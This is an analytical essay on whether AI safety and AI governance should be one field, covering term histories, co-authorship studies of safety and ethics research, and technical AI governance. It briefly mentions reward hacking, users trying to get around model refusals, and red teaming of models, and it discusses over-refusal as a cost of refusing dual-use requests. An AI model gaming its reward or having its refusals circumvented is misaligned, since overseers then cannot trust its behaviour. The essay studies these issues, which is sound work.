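# Should AI safety and AI governance be one field, and what does separating them change in policy?

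## What AI safety and AI governance mean, and how they became two fields

AI safety and AI governance are two fields of research and practice that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People in AI safety mostly study how AI systems fail and how to make them behave as intended. People in AI governance study and design the laws, institutions, norms and incentives that shape how companies, governments and individuals build and use AI. The two fields took shape within a few years of each other, with some of the same people involved in both, and people now disagree about whether they should count as one. Some think the split makes sense among researchers but stops working once a government tries to write a rule. Others think that technical work on the most serious risks needs narrowly defined terms and would suffer if the two labels were used interchangeably.

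Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new AI model that may be better than human experts at breaking into computer networks. The technical work is to measure what the model can do, check whether its refusals hold when a determined user tries to get around them, and estimate how often such tests miss something. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, who sees the results, whether the company can overrule its own testers, and what to do if a rival is about to release a similar model with fewer checks. Experiments can't answer these questions, but nobody can answer them well without the measurements. For example, a law that bans the release of models above some level of danger does little if no test can detect when a model has reached that level.

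*AI Governance*, an early research agenda for the governance field by the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018), starts from a similar case. Dafoe imagines a leading lab that expects a big push to produce, within 6 to 24 months, AI with superhuman ability in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. He then lists what nobody would know: which capabilities will arrive first, how to build the system safely and how hard that is, and which deployment plans and forms of governance would turn out well for the world. He calls preparing for this scenario, along with the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI, "the AI governance problem", although the question of how to build the system safely belongs to AI safety.

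### Two senses of "AI safety"

In its broad sense, AI safety covers all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including proposals for rules and institutions. In its narrow sense, it means technical work on making AI systems behave as intended, often with catastrophic risks in mind. The broad definition already includes governance, so anyone who starts from it has largely assumed that the two should be one field.

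The best-known statement of the narrow sense is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It deals with "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and lists five research problems. A system with the wrong objective may cause side effects that its designer never wanted, or find a loophole that earns reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. An objective may be right but too expensive to check often, which is the problem of scalable supervision. A system may also try something dangerous while it is still learning, or meet conditions unlike those of its training. The paper's running example is a household cleaning robot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells one version, in which a robot exploring faster ways to mop must not push the mop into an electrical outlet.

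*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the fuller definition of an accident, in which a designer had some objective in mind and the deployed system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Amodei and his co-authors sorted these problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong. That leaves little room for harms caused mainly by a rushed launch or a missing regulator. The 2024 paper matches three of the original problems with real-world cases and looks for features that existing frameworks handle badly.

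Others have since used the word more broadly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that includes monitoring and systemic effects under "safety". The forum post *Branding* defends the term "AGI safety" (AGI being artificial general intelligence) partly because the field needs a term that also covers strategy and forecasting, and partly because engineers, politicians and military leaders already know what safety engineering is. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger said that AI safety is not a purely technical problem. He argued that keeping a human in the loop is expensive and that safety from extinction is a common good, so no single developer has enough reason to pay for it. He was including in AI safety what an economist would call a governance problem.

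Three narrower terms come up often in this debate. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is hard or impossible. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. It could happen even if alignment succeeds. Krueger (2026) points out in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that AI systems might end up aligned with companies that ultimately care about profit, not people.

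### Defining governance by what it is not

Dafoe's 2018 agenda gives AI safety and AI governance the same goal, helping humanity develop beneficial AI. Safety covers the technical questions of how to build AI. Governance covers the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it, and aims to ensure that those people have "the goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support, and organizational home" to do so for everyone's benefit. A footnote adds that the two can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work that beneficial AI requires.

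That footnote is open to the complaint that governance seems to have no definition of its own. If all work belongs to exactly one of the two categories, governance is whatever isn't technical work. Some people in the field are fairly content with this as a working label, but it covers an odd mix of problems. Studying the Manhattan Project helps explain how a state might develop and use a decisive new weapon, but is much less useful for understanding how AI could widen inequality through the separate decisions of thousands of firms. One practical defence of grouping these problems together is that the field is young, nobody yet knows which of them are the most pressing, and people can specialise later.

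Definitions that say what AI governance is, rather than what it excludes, have tended to be too broad. In the agenda and in a later essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research institute where he worked, Dafoe says the field's task is to work out how people can best manage the transition to advanced AI. Managing that transition surely involves solving the technical safety problem, so his definition includes safety too.

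Dafoe's lecture slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), define governance both descriptively and normatively. Descriptively, it is the set of processes by which people make and implement decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. Normatively, it is a good set of such processes, where "good" usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. LawAI's literature review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, similarly defines the field as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" that affect the research, development, deployment and use of AI.

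So the complaint is fair against the 2018 footnote and weaker against the later definitions, which do name a subject matter. But a field defined by its subject matter no longer has a clear boundary. For example, a method for verifying that a developer has kept to an agreed limit on training is engineering, and it is also part of how the law or treaty behind that limit works. Technical work that lets people set, check and enforce rules, such as evaluation or verification methods, is now called technical AI governance, and it has no obvious place in a scheme of two exclusive categories.

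Inside companies, "AI governance" often means the inventories, approval steps, policies and records with which a firm shows that its own use of AI complies with the law and internal rules. A compliance officer and a scholar of arms-control treaties may both say they work in AI governance but have read almost none of the same work. People who argue for joining safety and governance usually mean the scholar's field, and their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to the compliance officer's.

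### How the words changed

Krueger (2026), who took part in the history he describes, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the people who feared AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. In his view, they were trying to make their concern respectable by widening it to include ordinary engineering goals, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues as an example.

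Documents from those years mostly support his account of the words. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already used the phrase "AI safety engineering" in 2011, but at the end of 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its concern with superintelligent AI, was using "AI safety" as an umbrella term. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* divides safety work into the three kinds named in its title and discusses making systems safer "at various capability levels", which covers more than superintelligence. *Concrete Problems* followed about half a year later. Its abstract is about accidents in real-world systems, mentions "forward-looking applications" only in the last sentence, and does not mention extinction.

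The evidence about motive is thinner. That abstract would fit a wish to make existential risk respectable, but it would also fit a belief that cleaning robots and superintelligent systems raise some of the same problems. Krueger presents the claim about motive as his own view, and it should probably be read that way.

He also leaves out governance, so its history here comes from Dafoe. The work did not yet have a settled name in 2017, when Dafoe gave a talk in Boston on the urgent need for research on "AI grand strategy". The first draft of his agenda dates from July of that year and version 1.0 from August 2018. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility that AI will destabilise global politics*, he described almost a dozen people who had recently come together as the Center for the Governance of AI. The center was part of the Future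 of Humanity Institute, whose best-known work on AI was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe still described the field as "in its infancy".

AI safety and AI governance seem to have begun as a division of labour among people who were already talking to each other. Governance did not start as a breakaway from safety or a rival to it. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, cites that paper when he introduces AI safety, and gives safety its own chapter, "Technical Landscape".

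Meanwhile, the term "safety" had become broad enough to cause problems. Krueger recalls a stopgap distinction between "short-term" and "long-term" safety, though two other terms lasted longer. The distinction grouped research on fairness and accountability with self-driving cars, and it rested on the assumption that extinction was a distant worry.

"Alignment" at first meant the hard technical problem of building a system whose goals match its makers' closely enough that they can safely delegate to it. The meaning soon widened, a change Krueger dates to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate a list of fruit into French if a user set up the list cleverly, but it did not follow instructions, and developers needed alignment techniques to turn such a model into a product. Researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want.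 This differs from giving a model the right goals, since a model with the right goals can still fail out of ignorance. Krueger adds that when developers call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them, and they have no convincing proof.

Krueger does tie the term "existential safety" to dilution. He and Andrew Critch used it in the title of a long report on how 29 directions of AI research bear on existential risk, which their Berkeley colleagues announced in CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020). Krueger therefore has a stake in the story. Critch's 2020 overview of AI research areas supports Krueger's account, except that Critch was protecting the ordinary meaning of "safety" as well as the existential one, and Krueger mentions only the latter. Critch defines AI safety as getting AI systems,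 including self-driving cars, to avoid risks in general. He grants that a broad label may help to build a coalition, and warns against insisting that "AI safety" must always mean existential safety.

According to Krueger, by 2026 "AI safety" had again become shorthand for existential safety, while also covering a larger set of concerns. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

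### Three things that "merging" can mean

People who say that safety and governance should be one field may mean any of three things. They may want one research community, in which technical and institutional researchers train and publish together and compete for the same grants. They may want one vocabulary, presumably with "AI safety" in its broad sense as the common name. Or they may want one set of policy instruments, in which every tool a government or firm uses to act on a risk, such as an audit, a reporting duty or a liability rule, draws on both technical and institutional expertise from the start.

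Critch is the clearest example of someone who accepts one of these proposals and rejects another. He rejects the shared vocabulary. He defines safety, existential safety, ethics, governance and alignment separately, and compares treating them as the same to using knives and forks interchangeably. Yet he also thinks that present technical research can reduce existential risk mainly by serving what he calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures on AI developers to bring about or avoid some effect on society. He reasons that lawmakers rarely impose a standard that looks technically impossible. While the methods for meeting a demand are still ten years of research away, a large company can keep saying that nobody could meet it. That claim is harder to make once the methods exist, so computer scientists can make a rule politically possible by publishing honest partial solutions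 before anyone proposes the rule.

His ratings of research areas reflect the same view. He gives interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model) and accountability in machine learning 8 out of 10 each for helpfulness to existential safety. He gives 1 out of 10 to making systems robust to unfamiliar conditions, one of the five concrete problems of 2016. He calls the scores entirely subjective, so they should not be relied on, but they do show that someone can go a long way towards shared tools while still insisting on separate terms.

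Dafoe combines the proposals differently. He defines two mutually exclusive categories and tells individual researchers to specialise according to their comparative advantage. But his later essay asks for the fields to be "in conversation with each other" and closely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking rather than isolated. He argues that the two kinds of work affect each other's value. They can be substitutes, since safety researchers have a lighter task if governments and companies calm the race between developers, and progress on safety likewise lightens the task of governance. They can also be complements, as when a technical advance in verification makes an international agreement easier to reach.

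Conversely, a government could call its entire programme "AI safety" and still put its evaluators and lawyers in separate buildings.

Each proposal also needs different evidence. Co-authorship data are evidence about the research community, but they provide little evidence about whether an audit rule needs both engineers and lawyers. The argument about vocabulary depends more on the effects of terms in statutes, where a loose term is much harder to fix than in a research paper. LawAI's review describes United States export controls of the 1990s that set a threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade as chips improved.

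Much of the published argument is about other pairs of fields. AI safety and AI governance are different kinds of work, since safety is the technical study of AI systems and governance deals with laws and institutions. A single harm, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid, can call for both.

AI safety and AI ethics differ mostly in the types of harm they cover and the communities that study them. Safety covers accidents and catastrophes, while ethics covers fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes an interview in which Critch says that present-day work on both contributes to existential safety.

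When AI safety is contrasted with AI security, safety concerns systems that go wrong by themselves, and security concerns people who attack, steal or misuse them. The distinction is also partly a dispute over labels. Krueger reports that political attacks on "AI safety" led to some rebranding as "AI security".

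## How separate the research communities are

Researchers have measured the gap between AI safety and AI ethics several times, but nobody seems to have measured the one between AI safety and AI governance. The ethics figures are still useful because anyone studying the governance gap would probably use the same methods and face the same problems.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, most of them in machine learning and language processing. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias"). They then used a language model to check titles and abstracts and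 remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller label papers by keyword. A paper that matches only safety keywords is a safety paper (2,874 papers), one that matches only ethics keywords is an ethics paper (2,959), and anything in between is mixed (609). They label authors from the combined scores of their papers and leave out everyone with only one paper, which removes 78% of authors. Of the 4,564 who remain, 1,233 are safety authors, 1,003 are ethics authors and 2,328 are mixed. So about half of the researchers with two or more papers have used terms from both lists, which is some evidence against a division into two camps.

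The main result is that 83.1% of co-author links join two people on the same side. That percentage means little without knowing what share would do so if people picked co-authors at random, which depends on the sizes of the groups. If the two groups are equally large, the random share is half. If one group has 90% of the people and the other has 10%, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and a result of 83% would be no sign of separation.

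The right baseline is hard to work out because it is unclear how Roytburg and Miller treated mixed authors. Their labelling rule contradicts their description of the 83.1% as links between people who work exclusively on one side. Under that rule, a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written one together, and the figure for those two groups would be 100%.

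Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% go to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. If there are only two groups, then for every link between them there are about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics. That means 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, stay within a group, which is exactly the published figure. Roytburg and Miller therefore most likely assigned each mixed author to whichever side that person's papers leaned towards.

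If the mixed authors lean the same way as the others, random pairing would produce about 51% same-side pairs. Even a 70–30 split would produce only 58%, and treating mixed authors as a third group would lower the baseline to about 38%. To correct for chance, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among the authors and, separately, rewired the links while keeping each author's number of links the same. Both kinds of random network rarely matched the real one (p well below 0.01). So these researchers write mostly with people on their own side, and group size doesn't explain it.

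The 83% probably still overstates how much researchers prefer to work with their own side. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, which makes them more likely to get the same label. For someone with only two papers, one joint paper is half the evidence for their label. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so the shuffled networks look more mixed than they would in a fair comparison. The figure also isn't compared with those for other neighbouring specialisms. Computer vision researchers presumably write mostly with each other too, and that isn't considered a split in the field.

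### Bridges and distances

The study's second well-known claim, according to the abstract, is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. The results are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking people on the two sides.

With the labels shuffled at random, though, the figure is 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration is therefore a feature of the network as a whole. A few people write with many others, and they sit on the short paths between nearly everyone, regardless of label. The argument that the bridges are fragile has the same weakness. When Roytburg and Miller remove the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths that run through the top 1% drops from 58.0% to zero, but it also drops to zero in both kinds of random network.

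The results on distance are better evidence of a gap, but the gap is small. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group and within-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

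The study supports the fairly ordinary claim that researchers tend to write with people who work on similar topics, but not the claim that they form two isolated groups that would lose contact if a handful of people left. Roytburg and Miller also acknowledge that they excluded journals, preprints and industry reports, where much safety work appears.

### Where governance goes in these counts

None of the twelve conferences is a law, political science or policy venue, so the sample excludes most governance research. Most of the governance papers in the sample were classified as ethics. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are both on the ethics keyword list, and the instructions for the language model also put AI governance under ethics. The safety list includes "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom", although competition between developers is a central topic of Dafoe's governance agenda.

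*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, so the safety papers come from an earlier review and from the output of 35 labs and some individual researchers. These safety sources include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and RAND, a policy research organisation. A GovAI paper on regulation could therefore count as safety here and as ethics in the study described above.

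Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers have become more alike over time, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. They warn that some of this may be due to AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose sound more alike. One of them also read every abstract and sorted the papers by the risks they deal with. Weak governance was a concern in both sets, along with opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and malicious use. Ethics papers mostly treated governance as a way to assign liability and hold people to account, while safety papers more often treated it as a way to keep systems robust and reliable throughout their use.

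This suggests that governance, at least as a topic, is spread across both literatures rather than separate from them. It doesn't show how often safety and governance researchers work together. *Whose Safety?* (2026), the newest collection, covers 69,290 papers from ten venues, but it doesn't show this either because it again compares safety with ethics.

The gap between safety and governance may not be like the gap between safety and ethics. AI governance developed among people who already knew the safety researchers, which suggests closer ties. But a lawyer and a machine-learning engineer share less training than two computer scientists who study bias and robustness, and they publish in different places. Co-authorship with safety researchers could therefore be higher or lower for governance than for ethics.

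### Several communities inside AI safety

It also matters which safety researchers a study counts. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tested the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic papers for work on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", together with terms for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following references from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 after dropping papers that were not primarily about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

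They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The next largest groups cover a lack of monitoring, badly specified systems and a lack of means to enforce control, followed by unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing conditions. The smallest group covers undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent would accept correction.

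The search terms partly guaranteed this result, since a search for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data. The review also leaves out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, the websites where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this omission. Still, the review makes it hard to treat safety researchers as one group, all equally distant from governance. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities may work in the same office as a governance researcher, while someone who works on mislabelled images may never have met one.

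For *What holds AI safety together?*, two social science PhD students chose papers differently and got a different result. They picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that practitioners treat as the canon, with 1,815 authors. Over 95% of those authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% have more than one affiliation across the papers, but they make up over 60% of the authors in the top quarter for linking others. The students compare the field to a trading zone, where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge and computing power while staying independent. Commenters objected that 200 papers is a narrow base and that a canon will look more connected than a random sample. The students compared types of employer, not safety with governance, but their method could be used to compare the two fields if someone added the governance canon.

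Co-authorship misses much of how a field forms. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, traces the history of how three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) brought several communities together. An epistemic culture is the set of shared habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The paper then examines how these ideas spread through online community-building (career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, prize competitions and research papers, the only one of the four that a co-authorship network can capture.

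People working on governance used some of the same channels. Dafoe, for example, described his new centre on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on the account by Ahmed and colleagues and describes this culture as a driving force behind much of today's research and policymaking. If so, its influence extends well into governance. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities. They may therefore be more separate from the rest of academia than from governance researchers.

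### Staff, fellowships and grants

Rough headcounts are the closest thing to direct data on safety and governance. In 2025, about 600 full-time equivalents worked at organisations doing technical AI safety work, and about 500 at organisations doing non-technical AI safety work. The comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, but some of the growth comes from the newer list including organisations that the older one missed. The numbers for each organisation are guesses based on staff pages and published work. Staff at two organisations have disputed theirs, one as too low and the other as too high.

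The "non-technical" category is also a poor measure of governance research. The 500 include campaign groups, a large funder and 50 people at the European AI Office, which is part of a government. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profile, another rough indicator, rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these tags themselves, and some may work on corporate compliance.

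Six organisations appear on both the technical and the non-technical side of the lists: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI. MIRI is on both because it moved from technical research to advocacy in 2024. People with the same employer don't necessarily do the same work, but these organisations don't treat technical and non-technical work as entirely separate.

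Career paths into AI safety and AI governance look more separate than the employers do. Research fellowships, the usual way into technical safety work, are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Roughly 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance and policy, with perhaps a few hundred graduates a year. Government jobs can require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and they often tie people to Washington or Brussels. None of this matters much for someone who studies the inside of a neural network. Governance employers report a shortage of people with both technical and policy knowledge, and separate training may be part of the reason.

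There seem to be no reliable figures on how grants are split between safety and governance. Only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in AI safety, broadly defined, so applicants from both sides probably often apply to the same funders.

### Technical AI governance

Some researchers have written about the boundary between the two fields. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". They say it can identify where governments or companies need to step in, for example by tracking how convincing AI-generated video has become. It can also inform the choice between possible rules, and enhance the options by supplying tools needed to enforce rules.

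They organise the area by capacities, meaning things that people need to be able to do in order to govern AI. There are six:

| Capacity | What it lets people do | An open problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Evaluate AI systems and their wider effects | Making evaluations reliable |
| Access | Study systems and data from outside, at an acceptable cost to privacy | Giving third parties access to models |
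| Verification | Check claims about how a system was built or behaves | Confirming where a chip is and what it is computing |
| Security | Protect systems from theft, tampering and misuse | Building models that resist harmful modification |
| Operationalization | Turn principles and laws into technical requirements | Translating policy goals into standards |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Follow how AI development and its effects change | Predicting future developments |

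They apply the first four capacities to four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. Verification, for instance, might mean checking which data a developer trained a model on, or whether a video came from an AI system.

Reuel and colleagues place technical AI governance within AI governance. They distinguish it from AI safety because it does not aim to make AI systems safer directly. Work that makes a system safer or more robust counts as technical AI governance only if it also supports governance.

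That is a reasonable rule for deciding what goes into a paper, but it's hard to apply to actual research. Machine unlearning, for example, is a set of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give it as an example of safety research on badly specified systems, while Reuel and colleagues list it as an open problem in technical AI governance. Both fields could run the same experiment for different reasons. An engineer might want to repair a model, and a regulator might want to know whether a company can obey an order to delete data.

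The author list is some evidence that people work across the two communities. The paper has 33 authors, from computer science departments, AI companies, policy institutes and safety organisations. Six worked on it while at GovAI, which is counted as entirely non-technical in the headcounts above. But a paper meant to cover a broad area will naturally have authors from a wide range of backgrounds, and Reuel and colleagues note that most of them do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

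They also write that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, because some of its questions are not technical, such as how to give countries affected by AI a fair say in international decisions. Some of the tools could do harm. For example, hardware that lets a government see who is training the largest models could also help it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

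It is unclear how much the area grew in 2025 and 2026, because no count of its researchers or papers seems to exist. One would be hard to produce with the usual methods, since a headcount has to classify each person as technical or non-technical. In 2026, employers were still reporting a shortage of people with both kinds of knowledge, which suggests that demand for them has grown faster than supply.

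## The case for treating them as one field

The most developed argument for a single field is in *What Is AI Safety?*, a paper by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) on what "AI safety" ought to mean. It proposes that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition, which the paper calls the Safety Conception, is nearly identical to the broad sense of "AI safety". It covers much of AI governance, since proposals for audits, licences and other rules usually aim to reduce harm.

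Many safety researchers would probably accept this definition if they saw it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think these researchers often work with a narrower one. They distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are using, from the operative concept, which guides how people apply the word. Wikipedia's article on AI safety has traces of both. It defines the field as covering accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but also describes it as particularly concerned with existential risk.

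The two philosophers describe two narrower rival views of AI safety. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, and a project counts as AI safety only to the extent that it uses engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

The Catastrophic Conception mostly separates AI safety from AI ethics. Under it, designing a treaty to prevent an AI catastrophe is safety work, but studying biased hiring software is not. The Engineering Conception comes much closer to separating safety from governance. It would exclude, for example, a licensing scheme based on the computing power that developers use in training. The case against the Engineering Conception is therefore directly relevant to whether safety and governance belong together,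 while the case against the Catastrophic Conception is mainly about safety and ethics.

### Defining a field by its aim

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They think a good one should explain why typical safety projects belong to the same field and help to reduce the harm that AI causes. In their view, a definition can reduce harm indirectly, by influencing which projects get money and which experts governments listen to.

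On the first purpose, the Safety Conception gives a simple account of what a philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would seek power has in common with an engineer who builds filters for unusual inputs. Both want to prevent harm from AI. The Engineering Conception leaves out the philosopher. The Catastrophic Conception doesn't easily cover the engineer, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data.

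A shared aim is still a weak basis for a field. Surgeons, hospital managers and the lawyers who draft food hygiene rules all want to prevent illness, but nobody expects them to train together or publish in the same journals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves use "field" to mean any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who study a subject. By that standard, safety and governance are one field only if their researchers form a cohesive community, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

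The Safety Conception also leaves out part of governance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude most questions about power and legitimacy, because people don't naturally ask them in terms of harm. They also exclude work that values transparency for its own sake and research on how AI could improve political representation. They accept that accountability rules can reduce harm but think these rules mainly serve justice for people whom AI has already harmed. In general, they expect safety research to take for granted that an outcome is harmful and measurable, so work that questions those assumptions often falls outside the field.

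On this view, safety research covers whether a law requiring a licence to train the largest models would prevent accidents, but not whether an unelected agency should have the power to refuse a licence. People in AI governance study both questions. Dafoe's definition of good governance includes legitimacy and inclusiveness as well as effectiveness, so a substantial part of his field would remain separate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to more than one field, which reduces the problem but means they are proposing an overlap between safety and governance rather than a full merger.

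### What a merged field would fund

For the second purpose, reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary versions of the safety community. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent, and governments consult people according to how much they know about preventing harm. The Catastrophic Scenario works the same way but counts only catastrophic harm from future systems. In the Engineering Scenario, all harm counts, but only engineering projects get priority and governments consult only engineers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safe Scenario is likely to prevent more harm than any other way of setting priorities.

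Almost by definition, a community that always picks the projects that prevent the most harm can't do better by taking some projects off its list. But the same reasoning would support merging AI safety with road safety, since a fund that could choose between them would also do at least as well as two separate funds. Real reviewers have to estimate how much harm a project will prevent, and some estimates are much harder to make than others.

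Suppose a merged field has a budget of 100 units. Work on easily measured harms, such as wrong answers from medical chatbots, prevents 2 units of harm per unit spent. Work on harms that are hard to measure, such as loss of control, prevents either 3 or 1, and nobody can tell which. Reviewers prefer results they can check, so they give the whole budget to the first kind of work unless a rule reserves 30 units for the second.

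| How the field spends 100 units | Harm prevented if hard-to-measure work yields 3 per unit | Harm prevented if it yields 1 per unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 on measurable work | 200 | 200 |
| 70 on measurable work, 30 reserved | 230 | 170 |

If the two possibilities are equally likely, the reserved share makes no difference on average. It helps if the higher yield is more likely, but reviewers who judged that correctly would fund the work anyway. The case for a reserved share therefore depends on reviewers being biased against work they can't easily measure.

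Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, and they count this against a field that focuses on future catastrophes. In a merged field, this difference would also give reviewers a reason to keep choosing work on existing systems. A reserved share carries its own risk, because it protects weak projects from competition.

Governance research might lose out in the same way. In his essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the research product itself, such as training people, building networks and giving thoughtful experts the standing to advise when a crisis comes. He expects any detailed plan for international control of AI to fail if it is written many years ahead, but thinks people learn a lot from writing one. A panel that compared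 a failed treaty plan with a working content filter would probably choose the filter. Dafoe was running a governance centre, so he had an interest in this argument, but the benefits he describes are still hard to measure.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention. They reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and that the merged field would still fund it if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't. This won't reassure someone who thinks catastrophic risk deserves most of the money, because the budget would depend on estimates of how much harm the work prevents, and that person disagrees with them about those estimates.

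Some of their practical arguments don't rely on an ideal community. If two teams run the same experiment on a current model, but only one presents it as a lesson about future systems, only that team has clearly done safety research under the Catastrophic Conception. This rewards people for adopting the right framing. A narrow definition can also help companies talk about safety while resisting regulation. Under the Engineering Conception, for instance, a developer could publish good work on robustness, oppose every audit law and still claim to take the whole of AI safety seriously.

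Their recommendations mostly concern ethics. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same venues, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They don't ask companies to merge safety teams with policy teams. That would need a further argument, because people who test models and people who negotiate with regulators use different methods as well as worry about different harms.

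### How safety depends on use

Another argument for joining the fields is that AI safety is sociotechnical, meaning it depends on people and organisations as well as machines. On this view, anyone who studies only the model will miss some of the causes of harm.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) uses the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The harmful part is the web page, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could train the model to refuse such requests only by making it refuse to write ordinary emails too. The same is true of homework questions, since the model can't determine whether a student is cheating.

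They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. A company that hosts a model can also look for suspicious patterns across hundreds of requests from one account, which is easier than judging each request alone. They want outside organisations to lead red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A developer has good reason not to look very hard, because if it builds a powerful attack tool for such a test, it may find a danger it can't fix and then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a product that people could use for attacks.

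Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim mainly to misuse. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally made another for sexual images of adults made without their consent, but removed it after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. Some of their other examples rest on judgements about what the models of early 2024 could add to an attacker's abilities, and those judgements may not hold for later models.

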